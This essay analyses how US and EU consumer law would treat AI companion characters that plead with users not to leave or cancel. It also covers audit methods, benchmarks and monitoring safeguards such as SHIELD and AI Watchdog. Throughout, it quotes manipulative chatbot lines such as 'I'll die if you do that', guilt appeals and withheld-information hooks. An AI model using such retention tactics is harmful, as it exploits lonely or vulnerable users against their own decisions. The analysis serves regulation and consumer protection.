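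EU law draws a similar line. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a company that stores a user's material is not liable for it until it knows the material is illegal. This exemption fits a description in a public catalogue much better than a reply that the company's own system generates.

The defence is stronger when the user who complains wrote the clingy character herself, at least if she is only ending a conversation. Even then, the company can set limits that no character can override, such as requiring every character to accept a second goodbye.

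### After a warning

Suppose a user sends the company screenshots of a character begging her not to delete her account, and nothing changes for six months. The first plea may have been an accident, but after the warning, the company has decided to keep selling a product that does this.

A company's knowledge matters under three laws. Under the DSA, a company can lose its protection for a stored character description if the description is itself illegal and the company knows about it. Under ROSCA, knowledge is part of what the FTC must prove to get civil penalties. Knowledge also makes it harder for a company that took no measures to claim it met the "reasonable measures" standard in Washington's law.

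The companies behind the apps in the farewell study can hardly claim ignorance of the problem, since the study named them in 2025. There is also evidence that safeguards can help. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) tested SHIELD, a second language model that checks a companion's replies for unhealthy emotional dynamics. Across five models, SHIELD cut inappropriate replies from 10–16% to 3–8% while leaving 95% of appropriate exchanges alone. The test used invented single exchanges, so the figures may not hold for a two-year relationship, and even a 3% rate would mean many inappropriate replies on a popular app.

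### How a regulator could prove a pattern

The Hungarian case suggests that one genuine screenshot can prove that a false statement was made, but a single screenshot shows very little about how a persona usually responds to a goodbye. The user may have asked for the behaviour twenty messages earlier, the same goodbye may get a different answer on the next try, and the company can say that it has since changed the model. Nobody outside the company can check other people's chats to see how common the behaviour is.

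A regulator could instead test the app as the farewell study's researchers did, and add what their audit left out:

1. Write a set of goodbyes, cancellation requests and deletion requests, and send each many times.
2. Use both new accounts and accounts with weeks of history, and give some of the simulated users signs of loneliness or distress. Without them, the test would miss the targeting that Williams and Carroll found.
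3. Have at least two people sort the replies without knowing which app or version produced them.
4. Repeat the test after each major update, and with different characters.

Suppose 54 of 200 goodbyes get a manipulative reply, a rate of 27%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of goodbyes. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73/200), or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between 21% and 33%. Testing four times as many goodbyes would halve the margin.

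Suppose the company updates its model and the count falls to 36 in 200, or 18%. That is a drop of nine points, with a margin of error of about eight, so the real improvement could be anywhere from one to 17 points. The test therefore wouldn't support a claim that the company had cut the problem by a third. Even if the test found no manipulative replies in 200, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

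The formula is also valid only if the 200 goodbyes are independent and typical. If all of them were sent to one popular character, the result would apply to that character rather than to the app as a whole.

Outside testing can show how often a persona pleads with users to stay, but not why it does so or whether the plea works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how much it changes what they believe or do. To learn whether the plea works, a regulator would want the company's own A/B tests, of the kind Chai published voluntarily and the FTC has demanded from seven companies. To find the cause, the company's engineers could run the model with and without the system prompt, then with and without the character description. If the model still pleads after both are removed, the plea came from training,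 and the regulator would next want the reward data.

### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts, seem like a ready-made version of this. The best known, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, and used three other models to judge the replies. The judges found one of the six, "user retention", in 77% of replies on average, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

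Kran and colleagues define user retention as trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is, so the 77% does not measure how often chatbots plead with users to stay. The prompts were adversarial, each model answered each prompt once, and the test could not include the private system prompts of commercial products. All 14 models are now old.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used more natural material in a successor, *EUDAIMONIA*. They took 969 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, rewrote about two-thirds of them, and checked the replies of 26 models against nine rules. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. Across all nine rules, Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5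 28.6%. Grok-3, which came out 19 months before Grok-4.7, failed 67.3%, so a developer can evidently change this behaviour fast. Letting models reason longer before answering made no difference.

Violation rates were higher in 229 longer conversations that the researchers kept unpublished so that companies couldn't train on them, but even these had only two to five turns. *CogManip* (2026) criticizes static, single-turn tests in general for differing substantially from real conversations. The problem is worse for goodbyes, because an opening message is almost never a goodbye. Judging the replies is easier. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), which reuses INTIMA's categories, including one for retention, had three models judge each reply and found that all three disagreed in only about 1.6% of cases. A regulator can use these benchmarks to see which models tend towards false intimacy, but someone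 still has to say goodnight to Talkie's characters to learn how they respond.

### A dog that barks at manipulation

If regulators can't monitor private chats, the user's own software might be able to. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate model detects a dark pattern. They tested it on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate them ten times. One group had no dog. Two groups got a briefing beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The other two got warnings during the chat, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer in writing.

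Only the dismissable warning clearly worked. People who got it followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group without the dog. In one choice, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Half of the group without the dog picked it, compared with 13% of those with the dismissable warning. Requiring a written answer had no detectable extra benefit, though 30 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest difference.

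Participants could also flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The dog didn't change that, even where it changed what people chose. Regulators therefore have another reason not to rely on complaints, since most people steered by a chatbot may never report it.

The study covered five of DarkBench's six categories but left out user retention, so it doesn't show whether a warning bark would help a user whose AI companion is begging her to stay, or whether she might resent it. The detector also raised false alarms and agreed with the script only about 80% of the time.

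### Developers' own rules

Some developers have published rules against this behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside the company, says that ChatGPT's default personality should be warm without seeking emotional bonds, and should not have "fears" of "death". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should not optimise for engagement or reliance, but also that training is difficult and Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

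There is little evidence of compliance. In October 2025, OpenAI said an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI ran the tests itself, including one for emotional reliance. EUDAIMONIA, which is independent, reports that the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models still fail a fifth to more than a quarter of its checks, though some of its rules are stricter than the companies' own.

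One person Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a companion on ChatGPT. When he told it that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. This isn't necessarily a breach of OpenAI's rule, because the rule concerns the default personality and he may have asked for a girlfriend who worries. But it shows that a rule about defaults does little to protect people once they have set up a persona.

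Published rules could still matter in court. A company that promises not to prolong use for its own sake has made a claim about its product, and the FTC can check that claim against internal records. Companion apps that make no such promise avoid that risk, which is unfair to the developers that make one.

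## One goodbye and one cancellation under each rule

In the constructed example below, an adult pays $20 or €20 a month for a companion app where she talks privately to a single character. Her plan renews automatically, and the price is the same however long she chats. On Monday she ends a conversation by typing "good night, I have to go". On Friday she asks to end her subscription by typing "I want to cancel". When a plan ends, the company moves the customer to a free version with the same character and deletes her old chats after 30 days.

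Each time, the character gives one of six replies and does not repeat it. The company has no sign that the user is ill, grieving or in debt. On Monday she can close the app whenever she likes. On Friday, one version of the app shows a cancel button beside the reply, and the other shows no cancel button until she has answered the character.

In the table, "barred" means the company would have little defense, and "arguable" means an authority would have a case but could well lose it. The verdicts are based on the laws in force in early December 2026.

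| The character's reply | Monday, US | Monday, EU | Friday, no button until she answers | Friday, button beside the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("Sleep well", or "Okay, shall I open the cancellation page?") | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed in most places | Allowed |
| "I'll be so lonely" | Arguable | Arguable | Barred in California, arguable elsewhere | Allowed in the US, arguable in the EU |
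| "I'll die if you do that" (false) | Arguable | Arguable | Barred | Barred |
| A true warning about deleted chats | Allowed | Allowed | Barred in California, arguable elsewhere | Allowed |
| A half-price offer | Allowed | Allowed | Barred in California, arguable elsewhere | Allowed |
| A change of subject | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |

### Monday: "good night, I have to go"

Nothing in the Monday columns is clearly unlawful. ROSCA and the renewal laws don't apply because her payments don't change. The DSA's design ban doesn't cover a private app, and the AI Act's ban requires significant harm. The remaining possibilities are Section 5 in the United States and the UCPD in Europe.

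"I'll be so lonely" would make a weak case under both rules. The FTC would have to show that one sad sentence misled a reasonable adult or caused substantial injury, and a European authority would have to show that staying in a chat is a transactional decision. In the farewell study, De Freitas and colleagues reviewed conversations in which people replied after their chatbot said, "Please don't leave, I need you!" Only 2.1% showed curiosity, while 54.2% were polite. One reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." Such lines therefore seem to work more through politeness than curiosity, which is a good reason to call them manipulative, though the injury is slight.

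"I'll die if you do that" is false, but the company would answer that no adult believes it. One participant in the same study clearly didn't believe it, and replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The case against the company is much stronger if this subscriber writes back, "Please don't die, I'll stay," because the company then has a record of a customer acting on a false statement.

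The other replies are easy to defend on Monday. If the company deletes chats after a year, it is useful to tell her that her oldest ones will be deleted tonight. A half-price annual plan is an ordinary advertisement, but "tonight only" must be true because the UCPD's blacklist bans false claims that an offer is about to end. If the character ignores her goodbye and asks about her favourite film, she can close the app.

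The DFA would strengthen the European case against both emotional lines, but it would not make a single "I'll be so lonely" automatically unlawful.

### Friday: "I want to cancel"

For Friday's cancellation, when the cancel button appears usually matters more than how the message is worded. Even a truthful warning about deleted chats breaks California's rule if the button appears only after it. With one extra message, the process may still be "simple" under ROSCA, and the message might not be a disproportionate barrier under the UCPD.

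The version without a cancel button would fail in Germany even if the character was polite. France also requires a cancel button on subscription websites, according to ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres. The network wants consumers to be able to cancel any online subscription in the EU in no more than two or three clicks.

A chatbot that changes the subject when a subscriber asks to cancel does no harm if there is also a working cancel button. If there isn't, the subscriber can't stop the charges, which is about as clear a breach of ROSCA as the statute's undefined wording allows.

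"I'll die if you do that" is the only reply that a cancel button wouldn't make acceptable. It sounds like melodrama in Monday's goodbye, but during Friday's cancellation a subscriber could reasonably take it to mean that the company deletes the character when the payments stop. In this example the company doesn't, so the reply is a false statement about the consequences of cancelling, and the company can't avoid responsibility by saying that the model made it up.

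American and European rules treat "I'll be so lonely" beside a cancel button differently. American renewal law protects the subscriber's ability to cancel, which she still has. In Europe, keeping the plan is clearly a transactional decision, so the dispute is about whether the company is exploiting power over her. The argument that it is doing so is fairly weak here, because she keeps the same character on the free version. It would be stronger if cancelling turned her "husband" back into a friend.

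According to 东方财富网, the designs banned in the leaked DFA draft include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. "You're making a mistake" would fit that description better than "I'll be so lonely."

### The same week for a free user

For a free user, the case against Monday's plea under European rules is stronger if the app shows advertisements or sells extra messages, but the answers under American rules hardly change.

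On Friday she has no subscription to end, so ROSCA and the renewal laws don't help her. She probably wants to close her account, so "You're on the free plan, so there's nothing to cancel" would be true but unhelpful. A false claim that deletion is impossible would still be open to a strong challenge under Section 5 or the UCPD, and European data-protection law may give her the right to have her personal data erased.

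The half-price offer changes the most, because it is a retention offer to the subscriber but a sale to the free user. If the free user types "ok, fine" and the company charges a stored card every month, ROSCA's rules on disclosure and consent apply from the start. A two-word reply to a character she is trying to leave would be poor evidence of express informed consent.

### The same week for a 15-year-old

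As of early December 2026, general consumer law protects a 15-year-old somewhat better than the adult, but no American companion-chatbot law in force restricts what the character may say to her when she leaves.

That changes on 1 January 2027, when the Washington and Oregon laws take effect (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). California's Adam's Law follows in July. The next table covers her "good night" and assumes the company knows her age. In the table, "barred" means the company must take reasonable measures to prevent the reply, as all three laws require.

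| Reply to the 15-year-old | Washington | Oregon | California, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleep well" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "I'll be so lonely" | Barred | Barred | Arguable |
| "I'll die if you do that" (false) | Barred | Barred | Arguable |
| A true warning about deleted chats | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A half-price offer | Allowed, unless tied to the relationship | Allowed | Allowed |
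| A change of subject | Arguable | Allowed | Arguable |

Morgan Lewis's short summary of the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* says that a chatbot "cannot" simulate distress when a minor wants to end a conversation. The bill itself requires only reasonable measures to prevent this. It also covers minors who want to spend less time on the app or delete their accounts, and it extends to any attempt to "arouse guilt or sympathy". But it applies only to "unsolicited" messages, so it may not cover users who ask for a clingy character.

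The first technique on the Washington State Legislature's list is prompting a minor to return for emotional support. Even a kind goodbye can do this, such as "Sleep well, and come and talk to me if you feel sad". A company would do better to stop after "Sleep well".

These laws protect her less on Friday, when she cancels her subscription, because neither Washington's nor Oregon's clause on leaving mentions cancellation. Washington's separate rule on spending would cover "Take the half-price plan so we can stay together", but not a plain offer of 10 a month.

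In Europe, it would remain arguable whether a chatbot's single sad goodbye violates the proposed KIDS Act. For Roeingh, a bot that acts upset when a child leaves falls in the grey area where regular use turns into reliance.

### How one changed fact alters the answer

A visible cancel button resolves much of the question about Friday's cancellation, but it makes no difference to Monday's goodbye, since she could always close the app. Repetition matters more for the goodbye. One ignored goodnight is trivial, but a third gives a European authority evidence of persistence. For the cancellation, an authority may need only one exchange as evidence if the button is missing.

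Payment determines whether ROSCA and the renewal laws apply. It matters less for deception, since a false statement can mislead a free user too. A statement about billing or deletion is easier to prove false than one about the character's feelings.

A company can breach the UCPD even with a visible cancel button if it exploits a vulnerability it knows about, for example if the character uses a bereavement the subscriber has confided to argue against cancelling. The company might say that none of its staff knew about the death, but that argument should fail if its system had stored the fact and used it to write the reply.

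### A goodbye that may signal suicide

"Good night, I have to go" is a routine goodbye, but when a user who wrote about killing herself the evening before says "Goodbye, and thank you for everything," she may mean that she is about to do it. A rule that made the app stop at every goodbye would have it reply "Sleep well" to her, or nothing. This is the best argument against a strict duty to stop, and it is decisive if the duty has no exception.

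The American laws already point towards an exception. Washington's crisis rules cover users of every age and require reasonable methods for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders, and replies that refer people to a hotline or text line. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* mentions mandatory interruption of the conversation alongside crisis referral. According to Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law*, Oregon companies must also publish each year how clinical best practices guide "ongoing engagement" with users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, so the state's legislators evidently expected some of these conversations to continue.

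But an exception for crises doesn't have to protect pleas such as "I can't live without you," which shift attention from the user to the character and make someone in danger responsible for the supposed feelings of a piece of software. The app can drop the character's voice, ask "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", give the crisis line and keep answering if she wants to talk.

The wording of Oregon's statute seems to cover a chatbot telling a minor who wants to leave, "Think what this would do to your mother." The message tries to arouse guilt, even when its purpose is to keep the minor alive. A court would probably not find a company's measures unreasonable because of such a message, but the legislature could have made that explicit.

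A company could also abuse safety checks by having its characters ask every user, every night, whether they are safe, in order to prolong the chats. This would be harder to hide if the company had to record what triggered each check and exclude the extra minutes from its engagement figures. How long a chatbot should keep a suicidal person talking is a clinical question, and these laws leave it to the companies' protocols.

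The KIDS Act would generally stop a companion from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, because memory strengthens attachment. Roeingh points out that a system with no record of what a child disclosed the night before could miss the meaning of the child's goodbye. The proposal therefore allows an exception where memory is necessary for safety. A company relying on it could let its crisis detector read old chats but withhold them from the companion.

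### A user who asked for a clingy character

Some adults choose a jealous or needy character. They may enjoy the drama, or want to practise saying no to someone who takes it badly. If such a character didn't mind a goodbye, the company would be selling them a worse story. ITIF's comparison with books in the dispute over addictive design applies here, since nobody thinks a publisher should remove the sad parts of a novel because readers stay up to finish it.

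This is a good argument for allowing Monday's "I'll be so lonely" when an adult has asked for it. Domínguez de Olazábal answers the general point by saying that people's enjoyment of a service is weak evidence that they want companies to keep testing ways to hold them longer than they intended. That is right about most users, but someone who has switched on a clingy character has told the company what she wants, at least for the moment.

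People can change their minds mid-story, though. The Character.AI user whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had gone along with a possessive character until it threatened suicide. So the choice should be easy to undo from inside the chat, with a phrase or button that ends the scene whatever the character's description says. The choice also shouldn't apply to canceling the subscription, because a user who asked for a jealous boyfriend in a story didn't ask for him to handle her billing.

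For minors, the answer depends on the state. Oregon's word "unsolicited" gives a company a defence if a 15-year-old asked for the behaviour. That defence would be weak if she had only tapped on a character called "Clingy GF", because the app recommended it to her. Washington's clause has no such exception, and the state's list also includes mimicking a romantic partnership, so in Washington the company should not offer her that character.

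### An unfinished task

Suppose the companion has been helping the subscriber with a job application that closes at midnight. At 11:30, before submitting the application, she types "good night, I have to go." If the companion said only "Sleep well," it would let her down, and most people would be annoyed to learn that a consumer-protection rule had prevented it from reminding her.

No law in force forbids the reminder, but it resembles the most effective line in the farewell study, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". That line works because it holds back the information. In the researchers' review, everyone who replied to it expressed curiosity, often with something like "Sure what is it?"

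An honest reminder can put the information in the goodbye itself: "Good night. You haven't sent the application, and it closes at midnight." She can then decide what to do without replying. If the character instead says only that it has noticed something about her application, she has to stay to find out what.

A company could still create unfinished tasks, for example by starting a quiz or a new chapter around a user's usual bedtime. The test should be whether the task is the user's own or one the app started. The job application counts as her own because its deadline exists outside the app and matters to her tomorrow. Calling the product a productivity tool wouldn't help the company much in Washington, where the exemption for such tools doesn't cover a bot that both sustains a relationship and produces replies likely to stir emotion.

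### Design rules

A company that sold the same app in California, New York, Germany and France, and wanted to satisfy the strictest law already in force on each point, would need to follow these rules:

1. Keep a labelled cancel button outside the chat at all times, and add the EU's withdrawal function during the cooling-off period.
2. Show a discount or a warning about cancelling only beside a working cancel button, and never make the customer answer the character first.
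3. Stop the character from making false statements about charges, deletion or what happens to it when a plan ends.
4. Keep what the app knows about a user's grief, illness or debt out of any attempt to change her mind.
5. Tell users that they are talking to software, and run a crisis protocol that takes priority over the character.

Laws that states have already passed add more in 2027:

6. When a minor says goodbye, wants to cut down or asks to delete her account, accept it without sadness, guilt or an invitation to return for comfort. Apply this to anyone the company has reason to believe is under 18, which is the test in Oregon and Connecticut.
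7. Never tell a minor that a payment will keep the relationship going.
8. In California, from July, either determine users' ages by the prescribed methods or give everyone the protections meant for children.

Only the European proposals would require the rest. Germany's government has already questioned the need to replace the UCPD with a regulation, 东方财富网 reports.

9. Give adults a switch that stops the character from using the relationship to prolong a chat.
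10. Stop trying to change a user's mind once she has confirmed her decision, whichever exit she has chosen.
11. Provide a termination button for online subscriptions throughout the EU, as the leaked draft would require.
12. Keep a minor's earlier conversations out of later ones, except where safety requires them.

None of the first eight rules clearly forbids a character from saying "I'll be so lonely" to an adult who is going to bed, except where an app in California treats everyone as a child. A company could avoid most of the remaining doubt by giving all users the goodbye that Washington and Oregon require for minors and letting adults turn on a clingy character if they want one. It would need only one set of farewell messages and wouldn't have to guess which users are minors.
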